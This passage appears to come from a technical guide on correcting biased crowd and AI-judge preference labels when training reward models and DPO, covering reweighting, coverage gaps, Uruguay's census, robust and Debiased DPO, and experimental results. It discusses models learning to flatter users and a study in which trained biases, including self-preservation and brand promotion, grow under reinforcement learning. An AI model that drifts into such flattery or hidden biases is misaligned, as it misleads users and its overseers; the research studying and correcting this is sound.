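If the crowd has judged the missing prompts, its votes can narrow the range, but only if the developer makes an assumption about how wrong they are. Suppose the crowd chose the agreeing reply on 70 percent of these prompts, and the developer assumes this figure is 0 to 20 points too high. The true share there is then between 50 and 70 percent, and the overall share is between 50 and 54 percent. This is much more useful than 40 to 60 percent, but it depends entirely on the assumption, so the developer should publish both ranges.

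The range for the average can be moderate even when we know nothing about the missing prompts. A reward model will still score replies to those prompts, and these scores may look as certain as the others.

### When ten comparisons stand for a fifth of the target

A trusted set can also include a type of prompt but have too few examples of it. Suppose a fifth of users' prompts are medical, but only 10 of the 500 trusted comparisons are. Each medical comparison then needs a weight of 0.2/0.02 = 10, and each of the others needs 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size falls from 500 to about 188. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points, and three-quarters of the variance comes from the ten medical comparisons.

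With many characteristics, counting each group by hand becomes impractical. The developer can instead use a model that predicts which sample an item came from, as in the section on reweighting. Here the two samples are the trusted set and the logs of the deployed system, and *inverse-odds weighting* gives each trusted item with characteristics x the weight

q(x) = P(from the logs | x) / P(from the trusted set | x)

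Suppose the logs contain 100,000 conversations, 20,000 of them medical. The weight is then 20,000/10 = 2,000 for a medical comparison and 80,000/490, or about 163, for any other. The ratio is just over 12 to 1, the same as the ratio of 10 to 0.82. If the trusted set had no medical comparisons, the formula would divide by zero.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) adds these weights to the correction from the previous section. The method weights both the human labels and the AI judge's scores on the labelled items, then compares the weighted scores with the judge's scores for the target. It relies on the same two assumptions as reweighting the crowd, except that here they concern which items people label.

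They also show that the right weights depend on the target. In their example, a social media company hand-labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. To estimate the share of problematic comments among the unlabelled ones, it would weight each labelled comment by the inverse of its odds of being labelled. To estimate the share across the whole platform, it would weight each by one over its chance of being labelled. It needs no weights to find the share among the labelled comments. With 500 trusted comparisons and 100,000 logged conversations, the first two targets are almost the same, but they can differ a lot when people have labelled a large part of the data.

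A common way to handle extreme weights is *clipping*, which sets an upper limit on them. This makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove. The table shows the effect in two versions of the medical example. In both, the true share of prompts on which people prefer the agreeing reply is 50 percent. In the first version, they prefer it on 58 percent of medical prompts and 48 percent of the others. In the second, the figures are 82 and 42 percent.

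| Largest weight allowed | Medical share after weighting | Effective sample size | Typical error, 10-point difference | Typical error, 40-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20% | 188 | 3.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 11% | 351 | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 2.5 | 6% | 464 | 2.7 points | 6.1 points |
| All weights equal | 2% | 500 | 2.9 points | 7.5 points |

Clipping helps if medical prompts are only slightly different, but does considerable harm if they are very different. The effective sample size improves in both cases, so it is a poor guide for setting the limit. The trusted set is too small to show which case applies, because its ten medical answers give a standard error of about 16 points for the difference. Labelling 40 more medical prompts would be better than any limit in the table, since it would cut the standard error to about 2.3 points without adding bias.

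Poor overlap also affects estimates of people's chances of joining the crowd. Beresovsky and colleagues simulated 1,000 crowd members and a reference sample of 100, and estimated an average whose true value was 1. With the method of Chen and colleagues, described in the section on reweighting, the typical error was 0.24 when the two samples over-represented the same kinds of people and 0.60 when they over-represented opposite kinds. A method that models which of the two samples each person came from had typical errors of 0.14 and 0.13 in the same two cases.

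The difference comes from people who are common in the crowd but rare in the reference sample. Chen and colleagues' method gives them an influence proportional to g, their chance of joining the crowd divided by their chance of joining the reference sample, and g has no upper limit. The alternative uses roughly g/(1 + g), which stays below 1.

### Extrapolating to people who could never take part

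Chen, Li and Wu (2024), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, distinguish stochastic from deterministic undercoverage. In the stochastic case, it is random who can't be reached, and they argue that the usual weighting methods still work. In the deterministic case, some people could never have taken part, for example because the voting site is only in English.

Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, argues that any estimate for kinds of people missing from the crowd rests on belief instead of evidence. A model of people's answers has to assume that patterns among participants also hold for these missing people. A model of participation would have to give them weight, but the crowd has none of them to weight.

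Zhang describes a two-phase method by Kim and Rao that makes the necessary assumption explicit. First, the statistician looks for a crowd member similar to each person in a reference sample and sets aside anyone without a close match. The statistician then gives each remaining person the answer of their closest match, and reweights the remaining people so that their average characteristics equal those of the whole reference sample, including the people set aside.

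Suppose users' mistakes come in five equally common levels of seriousness, and the crowd judged only the first four. It preferred the agreeing reply 70, 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time at those levels. The average level is 3 in the target but 2.5 among the levels the crowd judged. Reweighting those four levels to an average of 3 gives an estimate of 50 percent, which is right if the preference continues in a straight line to 30 percent at level 5. If it instead drops to 10 percent because people are much stricter about the most serious mistakes, the true overall share is 46 percent, but the crowd's answers on the first four levels would be the same.

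In *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching*, Czerniawska, Chlebicki and colleagues (2024) tested how much the shape of the relationship matters. They simulated 100,000 people and excluded a quarter of them from the crowd based on their recorded characteristics. The table shows how often the 95 percent intervals contained the true average.

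| Method | Straight-line relationship | Curved relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 97.0% | 30.4% |
| Copying the answers of the most similar crowd members | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Regression extended its straight line into the missing quarter and was badly wrong when the true relationship curved. Copying worked better, probably because many of the people barred from the crowd were similar to people just inside it. But copying doesn't always work. In another simulation by Czerniawska and colleagues, with about 50 recorded characteristics and nobody barred, one version of the copying method produced intervals that never contained the true value, while regression's did about 95 percent of the time. With that many characteristics, even the closest match in the crowd may not be very similar.

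The developer can't tell from the same data whether the participation model is right. Suppose 100,000 of 10 million users joined the crowd, and the developer assumes that everyone had a 1 percent chance of joining. Zhang gives two obvious checks. The estimated chances should add up to 100,000 across all users, and the weights should add up to 10 million across the crowd. The assumption passes both checks even if a third of users could never have joined. Separate chances for each age group would pass the same checks within every group.

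A developer could leave one characteristic out of the model, such as how often people use the assistant, and check whether the weighted crowd matches the target on it. This test is useful only if the characteristic is related to people's answers, but then it should probably have been in the model. Zhang calls this a dilemma, because building the best model leaves less to check it with.

The more reliable remedy is to ask some of the missing people. Zhang suggests drawing a random sample from everyone outside the crowd and calculating

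estimate = W × crowd average + (1 − W) × average of the new sample

where W is the crowd's share of the population. This is right on average however people came to join the crowd, as long as their recorded answers are accurate. *Data Integration by combining big data and survey sample data* (2020) also uses a random sample to estimate the part of the population that a large dataset misses, and extends the method to errors of measurement in either source. *Model Assisted Data Integration* (2026) notes that this kind of approach needs fewer assumptions about the large dataset.

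The gain is substantial when the large dataset covers most of the population, as government records often do. But a crowd made up of 1 percent of users would reduce the variance by only about 2 percent. Developers are therefore better off dividing the target by kind of prompt, as in the Swahili example, and using the crowd wherever trusted labels can correct it.

### Uruguay's 2023 census

Even a national census can have serious gaps. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) reports that Uruguay's 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3 percent of the population, up from 4.07 percent in 2011. In Montevideo, it missed about 18 percent of people in the poorest areas and 3 percent in the richest. It also missed about one in seven people aged 25 to 35.

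The statistics office added about 350,000 people from government records. This corrected the headcount, but the records included only sex, age and approximate location, with nothing on education or housing. The office also tried filling in missing households with answers from similar households it had counted. This barely changed the results, because those answers came from the kind of people the office had already found.

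The office then treated the households it had counted as a nonprobability sample. It estimated the response rate in each of about 4,500 small areas and gave every counted household a weight of one over that rate. It pooled areas that had too few cases with similar neighbours. It clipped the weights at 2.5, so households in areas with response rates below 40 percent got less weight than the formula required. Finally, it adjusted the weights to match the population by age, sex and region.

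The share of people in homes made of inadequate materials rose from 17.3 to 18.1 percent, and the share living in informal settlements rose from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. These changes look small next to the number of people missed, but Ferreira and Goyeneche give a formula that explains why:

bias = share missed × (average of those counted − average of those missed)

An estimated 24.3 percent of the people the census missed had inadequate housing, so the bias in the national figure is 0.103 × (17.3 − 24.3), or about −0.7 points. The figure was nearly right for the whole population, but it would have been wrong by 7 points for the people the census missed. Similarly, a crowd that is missing a small group could give a good overall average but a poor reward model for that group.

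The 24.3 percent comes from the weighting, so it doesn't confirm that the weighting worked. A separate follow-up survey found that the census had missed poorer areas most, which supports the direction of the change more than its exact size. The weights also assume that the missing households resemble their counted neighbours, which may not be true of households that are hard to find.

The government records also had gaps. They implied that the census had missed less than 4 percent of people in some remote rural areas, while the follow-up survey and fieldwork suggested about 20 percent. Ferreira and Goyeneche explain that the office therefore matched the records only at the regional level. A developer's logs could have similar gaps if they exclude users who have opted out of data collection.

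### How training creates new gaps

The pairs in a trusted set usually come from an earlier version of the model. Training changes the replies the model writes, so a set that covered them well at the start may not by the end.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 from the original model opens with lavish praise. A trusted set of 500 pairs contains 1,000 replies, so about one of them would open this way. If the reward model overrates such replies by 0.7, training with the same penalty as in the earlier examples (τ = 0.1) multiplies their odds by e^7, or about 1,100. About 52 percent of the trained model's replies then open with lavish praise. Reweighting the trusted pairs can't correct this, because a single reply would have to represent about half of the trained model's replies.

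A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the replies that people judged. With τ = 0.5, lavish praise would rise only to 0.4 percent, but the model would also learn less from correct rewards. The alternative is to draw new pairs from the trained model, have the trusted judges compare them, retrain the reward model and repeat. This takes more work, but the new labels cover the kinds of replies the model gives after training.

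### A bias that careful judges also reward

New labels don't help if the pairs never separate a bias from something people rightly value. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how a model's own replies can cause this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write two kinds of reply to prompts containing "can you". Only the better replies mentioned "AI". Mentioning "AI" stands in for any unwanted habit, such as promoting a brand.

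The researchers collected four replies to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 pick the best and worst. In 41.2 percent of the resulting pairs, only the best reply mentioned "AI", compared with 0.1 percent where only the worst did. When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time, so it chose replies with the word because they were better in other ways, not because it was biased towards the word.

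A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word itself. It scored the reply containing "AI" higher in 76.9 percent of new pairs with otherwise similar content. After reinforcement learning, the share of replies mentioning "AI" rose from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent. The researchers also tested nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a desire for self-preservation. All nine biases grew when the researchers repeatedly sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest reward.

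Trusted judges might not expose this bias. When people compared the same kind of pairs, only the winner mentioned "AI" in 36.1 percent of cases and only the loser did in 1.3 percent. If the crowd and the trusted judges both pick the better reply, the crowd's measured error is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. Both sets of labels are right, but the pairs lack a good reply that doesn't mention "AI".

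The developer can fill this gap with matched pairs of equally good replies, only one of which has the suspected bias. If the reward model scores that reply higher, but trusted judges are indifferent or prefer the other, the reward model has learned the bias. However, it is hard to know which bias to test for.

An unbiased reward model isn't enough to remove a bias if the language model writes its best replies only in the biased style. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that gave higher scores to replies without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring reply still increased the bias, because those replies usually contained the word. The developer therefore also has to get the language model to write good replies without the bias.

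Even with the reward model retrained on new replies, the bias grew rapidly in the first three rounds and did not fall substantially until the fifth, when quality was also improving more slowly. By then, both replies in most new pairs had the bias, so the comparisons no longer rewarded it, but they also included few good replies without it.

The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and it is an open question whether ordinary training produces one as strong. But when they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5 percent share was enough for the bias to grow about as much as it had with the original pairs.

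### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cells | The number of trusted and crowd comparisons for each important kind of judge, prompt and pair | Collect labels there, or report a range |
| Extreme weights | The effective sample size, and how much of the total weight the ten heaviest items have | Label more items of that kind |
| Results that depend on clipping | The estimate under several different limits | Report all of them until more labels are available |
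| A classifier that easily tells the two sets apart | Which items it identifies most confidently | Read them and look for a missing kind |
| A habit that appears mostly in winning replies | How often only the winner has it, compared with only the loser | Test it with matched pairs |
| New replies unlike the judged ones | A random draw of replies after each round of training | Have the trusted judges compare new pairs |

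The classifier can raise a false alarm by picking up a harmless difference, such as the date format in the logs. It can also understate a serious gap. The area under the curve, a standard measure of a classifier, is the chance that the classifier scores a random item from the logs higher than a random trusted item. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly.

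If the trusted set omits a fifth of the target's prompts but otherwise matches it exactly, even a perfect classifier scores only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. That is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the missing prompts still leave the overall share uncertain by 20 percentage points. So even when the classifier's overall score is low, the developer should read the logged conversations it is most confident are not from the trusted set.

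## Building the correction into the training loss

Subtracting 12 points from the crowd's average doesn't correct the 100,000 individual comparisons that the model trains on. Training minimises a *loss*, which is the sum of penalties for how badly the model predicts each comparison. The developer can adjust these penalties without changing the crowd's labels, so that the loss is the same on average as it would be with trusted labels.

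### One error rate for every comparison

The simplest adjustment treats the crowd's errors as random flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded choice has the same probability e of being the reverse of the intended one. Their method, robust DPO, replaces the usual DPO loss L with

[(1 − e) × L(recorded choice) − e × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2e)

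If e is 20 percent, this is 1.33 × L(recorded choice) − 0.33 × L(opposite choice). Suppose a judge intended to choose the agreeing reply. The record is right 80 percent of the time and wrong 20 percent of the time, so the average loss is

0.8 × [1.33 L(agreeing) − 0.33 L(correcting)] + 0.2 × [1.33 L(correcting) − 0.33 L(agreeing)]

The L(correcting) terms cancel and the L(agreeing) terms sum to L(agreeing), which is the loss the developer would have had without the flips.

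The correction makes training noisier. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent. They treat e as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. A trusted set lets us estimate e more directly, as the share of pairs on which the crowd and the trusted judges disagree.

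Tests of robust DPO have had mixed results. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, and flipped 40 percent of 10,000 preference labels at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reviews scored 0.99 with robust DPO and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found no such benefit with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They also flipped 40 percent of labels, and set robust DPO's assumed noise rate to the true value. On HH-RLHF, the model's replies beat the reference replies 79.7 percent of the time with robust DPO and 79.6 percent with ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, the figures were 55.2 and 55.5 percent.

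One possible reason is that the corrections cancel only across many similar pairs. For a single pair, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the model's reward lead for the recorded winner. This loss keeps falling as the lead grows, even when the recorded winner is wrong. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that corrected losses of this kind can be negative even when the original loss can't. A large model can therefore reduce its loss by memorising individual labels, including the wrong ones.

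### How a single error rate can make flattery worse

Both tests flipped labels at random, as the method assumes, but the crowd in the running example makes a different kind of mistake. The table shows 500 pairs that both the crowd and the trusted judges compared. The crowd agrees with the judges 80 percent of the time.

| | Trusted judge chose agreement | Trusted judge chose correction |
|---|---|---|
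| Crowd chose agreement | 230 | 80 |
| Crowd chose correction | 20 | 170 |
| Crowd's error rate | 8% | 32% |

The groups disagree on 100 pairs, so a developer who uses one rate will set e to 20 percent. Robust DPO then treats the crowd's 62 percent as if it came from a true share of

(62 − 20) / (100 − 40) = 70 percent

The true share is 50 percent, so the correction has moved the figure in the wrong direction, because undoing random flips always pushes a share away from 50 percent. In the first section's example (τ = 0.1), training on the raw labels produced a model that favoured the agreeing reply by 134 to 1. With this correction, the ratio would be about 4,800 to 1.

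The developer can avoid this by using a separate error rate for each direction. The crowd chooses agreement on 32 percent of the pairs where the trusted judges chose correction, and chooses correction on 8 percent of the pairs where they chose agreement. The estimated share is then

(62 − 32) / (100 − 32 − 8) = 50 percent

The matching loss comes from a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, whose method *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) later extended. It gives the two kinds of vote different weights:

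| Crowd's vote | Loss |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.13 L(agreeing) − 0.13 L(correcting) |
| Correction | 1.53 L(correcting) − 0.53 L(agreeing) |

A vote for correction now has more influence because the crowd seldom casts one by mistake. With 62 percent of votes for agreement and 38 percent for correction, the loss totals 0.5 L(agreeing) + 0.5 L(correcting), as it should. To use this loss, the developer has to know which reply in each of the 100,000 pairs agrees with the user. An AI classifier could identify those replies, but it would make some mistakes.

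The two-rate correction is also imprecise. For a single average, it equals the difference estimator from the section on subtracting the crowd's error, with λ set to 1/(1 − 0.32 − 0.08), or 1.67. The best λ for this crowd was 0.64. At 1.67, the estimate from the crowd and the 500 trusted labels is only as precise as one from about 309 trusted labels alone, so a developer who wants just the average should ignore the crowd. The two-rate loss is useful only for learning about many different pairs.

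### Favouring the first reply and favouring flattery

Nishimori and colleagues propose a different remedy, a *symmetric loss*, which doesn't require knowing the error rate. The penalties for the two possible choices always add up to the same constant, so random flips shrink the differences between models' total losses without changing which model has the lowest. When 40 percent of the labels were flipped, the best symmetric loss raised the win rate from 79.6 to 82.1 percent on HH-RLHF and from 55.5 to 60.7 percent on UltraFeedback.

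They argue that this also works when errors lean one way, such as when an annotator always favours GPT-4's replies over those of an older model. Their proof combines the two error rates into an average. This is valid for a judge who favours whichever reply comes first, as long as the order is random, because the errors then help every reply equally often. It isn't valid when the judge favours one kind of reply, as in their example.

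Suppose people prefer the agreeing reply 45 percent of the time. If the crowd mislabels 8 percent of those cases and 32 percent of the rest, it chooses the agreeing reply 0.45 × 92 + 0.55 × 32 = 59 percent of the time. A model trained with a symmetric loss learns to favour the reply the crowd chose more often, so it would learn to flatter people who would rather be corrected.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for errors caused by raters' state when they judge. Neural networks can often train well despite many random errors, but a reward model is likely to learn errors that consistently favour certain cues.

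### Errors that depend on the reply

Even two error rates may be too few. Suppose subtle and clumsy flattery are equally common, and the crowd's 32 percent error rate is an average of 44 percent for subtle flattery and 20 percent for clumsy flattery. Suppose also that, for each kind, people really prefer the flattering response half the time.

| | Crowd's figure | After the two-rate correction | True share |
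|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle flattery | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Clumsy flattery | 56% | 40% | 50% |

The average is right, but the model learns to reward subtle flattery and penalise clumsy flattery. With the same penalty as before, it would favour a subtly flattering reply by about 58 to 1.

Errors in real data probably vary in this way. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most correction methods assume uniform error rates, but people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very low to nearly 50 percent. At 50 percent, the robust DPO formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information about the intended choices.

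Another option is to model a specific suspected bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term to the DPO loss for how much each annotator favors a chosen attribute, such as length. In its experiments, correcting for length left a second bias in place. Training can also make the remaining biases worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a developer suppresses one bias, training exploits others correlated with it, and that sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely substitutes for length.

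Comparing annotators also can't reveal a bias that they all share, so the developer still needs trusted labels.

### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build the difference estimator into the loss. Their method, Debiased DPO, needs no error rates and no list of suspected biases. They use an AI judge for the cheap labels, and it labels the trusted pairs as well. The loss is

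average of L(cheap label) over the large set − average of w × [L(cheap label) − L(trusted label)] over the trusted set

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on the crowdsourced labels. The second estimates how much those labels distort the loss, using pairs that have both crowdsourced and trusted labels. The weight w adjusts for differences between the sources of the two sets of replies, and is 1 if the source is the same.

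In the running example, the first term averages 0.62 L(agreeing) + 0.38 L(correcting). On the trusted pairs, the crowdsourced label wrongly favours agreement 16 percent of the time and correction 4 percent of the time, so the second term averages 0.12 × [L(agreeing) − L(correcting)]. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves 0.5 L(agreeing) + 0.5 L(correcting).

Unlike the two-rate loss, this loss also works when errors depend on the reply. The trusted pairs show an 18-point error for subtle flattery and a 6-point error for clumsy flattery. The loss corrects each error separately, even if the developer never noticed that there were two kinds of flattery. But the model has to be able to tell them apart, and the trusted set needs enough of each. With 250 trusted pairs containing subtle flattery, the 18-point estimate has a standard error of about 3 points.

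When the two labels on a trusted pair match, the bracket is zero, so only pairs where they differ contribute to the correction. When the crowdsourced label favours the agreeing reply and the trusted label favours the correcting one, the bracket equals minus the model's current reward lead for the agreeing reply. Subtracting w times the bracket adds w times that lead to the loss, so training lowers the lead.

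As a result, the push from a trusted disagreement stays the same size as the model learns the pair, whereas in ordinary DPO it shrinks. A model that trained on these pairs for long enough could keep lowering the loss by memorising them. Xia and colleagues' theory avoids this by assuming that rewards have a limit, and in their experiments each model trained on the data only once.

The other consequence is that, with 500 trusted pairs and 100,000 crowdsourced ones, one wrong trusted label has as much influence as about 200 wrong crowdsourced labels. Before training, a developer should therefore check by hand the trusted pairs where the two labels disagree. If they disagree on 20 percent of the 500 pairs, that means reading only 100 of them.

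### Weights, coverage and three sources of error

The trusted pairs often come from an existing dataset, while the model being trained writes the cheap pairs. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each trusted pair by a *density ratio*:

w = (chance that the cheap source writes reply 1 / chance that the trusted source writes it) × (the same ratio for reply 2)

If the cheap source is three times as likely as the trusted source to write the first reply and half as likely to write the second, the weight is 1.5. These probabilities are usually unknown, so Xia and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier that tells the two sources apart. They trained it on half of the prompts and scored the other half.

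The method assumes that any reply that could appear in the cheap source also has some chance of appearing in the trusted source, and that extreme weights are rare. This is the coverage condition from the previous section, applied to replies. The ratio doesn't correct for differences between the two sets' prompts, because the theory assumes that both sets draw prompts from the same population.

Xia and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best one available. It has three parts:

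- error from the limited number of cheap labels
- error from the limited number of trusted labels, which is smaller when the two kinds of label agree more often
- error in the density ratio, which also matters less when the labels agree

All three parts grow when coverage is poor or the penalty for straying from the reference model is weak. Under the more favourable of two sets of assumptions, the first part is proportional to 1/√N and the second to √(d/n), where N and n are the numbers of cheap and trusted labels and d is the rate of disagreement. Halving the disagreement therefore reduces the second part as much as doubling the trusted set does. With 100,000 cheap labels, 500 trusted ones and 20 percent disagreement, the second part is about six times the first, ignoring constants, so more cheap labels would barely help. The proof also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

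### Estimating the win rate directly

Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption. It aims to maximise how often people would prefer the new model's replies to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for straying. At each step, the current model and the reference model write new replies and the AI judge compares them. The method then subtracts the judge's average error, estimated from the trusted pairs:

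estimated win rate = judge's win rate on new replies − weighted average of (judge's label − trusted label)

The weights depend on how likely the current model is to write each trusted reply, so they change throughout training. Writing and judging new replies at every step also makes DIPO use much more compute than Debiased DPO.

A variant called DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the win rate that uses only the trusted labels. At the default setting, this doubles the win-rate part of the objective but leaves the penalty unchanged, which Xia and colleagues acknowledge has the same effect as halving the penalty. DIPO+ is therefore hard to compare with DIPO, because some of any improvement may come from letting the model move further from the reference model.

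### Results with deliberately biased judges

The December 2026 revision of the paper tests the methods on writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering single questions. Xia and colleagues gave each AI judge a known bias. The review judge chose the first review when the two had similar scores. The summary judge chose the longer summary if the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. The dialogue judge, a small Qwen model, chose the reply it was more likely to write itself, if the difference in likelihood was large enough. The three judges agreed with the trusted labels on 63.0, 63.1 and 67.1 percent of pairs, respectively.

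A fifth of the pairs had trusted labels. The baseline mixed these with the untrusted labels and ran ordinary DPO. In the table, the win rate for reviews is against the starting model before training, and the other win rates are against replies or summaries from the datasets.

| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
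| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO beat the mixture every time and closed between 29 and 55 percent of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. It closed most of the gap on reviews, where the judge's bias was probably the easiest to correct. Both reviews in each cheaply labelled pair came from the same model, so the judge's bias towards the first one didn't favour any particular kind of review.

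The next table shows how the results for summaries depended on the number of trusted labels, out of 14,764 pairs.

| Trusted labels | Mixed, Haiku | Debiased, Haiku | Mixed, GPT | Debiased, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 740) | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% (about 1,480) | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% (about 2,950) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% (about 4,430) | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

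With Haiku as the judge, Debiased DPO did better with 10 percent trusted labels than the mixture did with 30 percent. A developer who already has both kinds of label should therefore not just pool them. With 5 percent trusted labels, the improvement was 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge but only 0.4 with GPT.

The density ratio made little difference. Using the estimated weights instead of setting them all to 1 raised Debiased DPO's win rate from 74.0 to 74.6 percent with Haiku and from 73.6 to 74.1 percent with GPT. The 95 percent margin of error on each figure was 1.1 points. Xia and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, so no pair could count much more than another. The test therefore doesn't show how well the ratio would work if the two sources were very different.

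DIPO was less reliable. On summaries, it raised the win rate judged by Haiku from 65.6 to 69.8 percent compared with a similar method using mixed labels, but the win rate judged by GPT fell slightly, from 67.7 to 67.0 percent. With 30 percent trusted labels, the GPT-judged rate fell from 68.8 to 63.5 percent. DIPO+ did much better, with win rates of 75.8 percent judged by Haiku and 72.2 percent judged by GPT at the default 20 percent trusted labels. The experiments don't include a run of DIPO with half the penalty, which would show how much of DIPO+'s improvement came from the extra trusted term.

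They also don't include a model trained only on the trusted fifth of the data, a comparison that might have changed the conclusion. Debiased DPO uses the full correction, equivalent to λ = 1, which adds more noise than it removes if the judge is poor. For a simple average in which both sets of labels split evenly, a judge with 63 percent agreement would make 2,950 trusted labels only as useful as about 2,000. Training a model is more complicated than taking an average, but a developer should try the trusted labels alone before adding an AI judge this weak.

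The margins of error account only for the choice of test prompts. Xia and colleagues trained one model for each result, so we don't know how much a win rate could change with a different random seed. Luck is unlikely to explain all the differences of 2 or 3 points, because they are fairly consistent across tasks, but any single one could be misleading.

### Correcting towards Haiku

AI models labelled all the trusted pairs in these experiments. For summaries and dialogue, Xia and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of human judges, although both datasets come with human preferences. A different model labelled the film reviews. Haiku also evaluated the results, so its win rates measure how well the method trained a model to produce text that Haiku rates as better.

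GPT-6 Luna had no part in the training, so its judgments are a useful check on Haiku's. Training entirely on Haiku's labels raised the win rate for summaries by 9.8 points when Haiku was the judge, but by only 5.2 points when GPT-6 Luna was. For dialogue, the increases were 7.5 and 5.2 points. Some of what these models learned was specific to Haiku's preferences. The difference can't be a failure of the correction, because these models had no biased labels to correct.

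A human panel would also teach the model its own tastes. To find out how widely other people share them, a developer can have a second, independently recruited panel evaluate the finished model. If the first panel sees a large improvement and the second sees none, the developer has to decide whether the model was meant to learn the first panel's tastes.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the noise that a full correction can add. It shows that any unbiased combination of trusted and cheap labels has a variance of at least S/n in each training step, where n is the number of trusted labels in the step and S is the variation in their effect on training that can't be predicted from the cheap labels. As with a simple average, adding more cheap labels can't lower this minimum.

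Their method allows some bias in return for less variance. Each step combines three *gradients*, which are the changes to the model that different labels call for:

a × (trusted labels) + b × (cheap labels on the large set) + (1 − a − b) × (cheap labels on the trusted pairs)

Setting a and b to 1 gives the full correction without density weights. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 uses only the trusted labels, and the reverse uses only the cheap ones. The remaining bias is 1 − a times the cheap labels' bias B. With plenty of cheap labels, the best value of a is

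B² / (B² + S/n)

The effect is easiest to see for a single average. With 500 trusted labels and the crowd that agrees with them 80 percent of the time, S/n is about 0.0003. That crowd has a 12-point bias, so a is 0.98 and the method applies almost the full correction. For a crowd with the same S but a bias of only 2 points, a is 0.56, and the typical error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 under the full correction.

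As in the section on pooling, B is unknown. Frankel and colleagues use the two halves of each batch of trusted labels to estimate what they need, and adjust a and b during training. They report better results than earlier methods when human labels are scarce, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. However, the method assumes that both sets of pairs come from the same population, so it can't replace the density ratio when the populations differ.

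### Doubly robust preference optimisation

An earlier method, from Xu, Ye and colleagues' *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), looks very similar to DIPO but guards against different mistakes. Like DIPO, it maximises the new model's win rate over the reference model. It first predicts that win rate with a preference model, which estimates how often people would choose one reply over another. It then adds a weighted average of the preference model's errors in predicting the recorded human choices.

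The weights require an estimate of how likely the reference model was to write each reply. As with the doubly robust estimator in the section on reweighting, only one of the two models has to be right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 10 percent would contribute about 1 percent. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, an error in the reward model affects the result directly, and an error about the reference model does the same in DPO.

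Xu and colleagues checked this on film reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 68.1 percent. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with the wrong one, or both. When both were wrong, the error was large and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons, but it was much smaller when either one was right.

However, the method assumes the recorded choices are correct. If the crowd chooses the agreeing reply 62 percent of the time, a perfect preference model predicts 62 percent, its errors average zero, and the correction changes nothing. DIPO uses almost the same formula, but it replaces the preference model with a biased AI judge and measures the judge's errors against trusted labels. Those labels, rather than double robustness, protect against the judge's bias.

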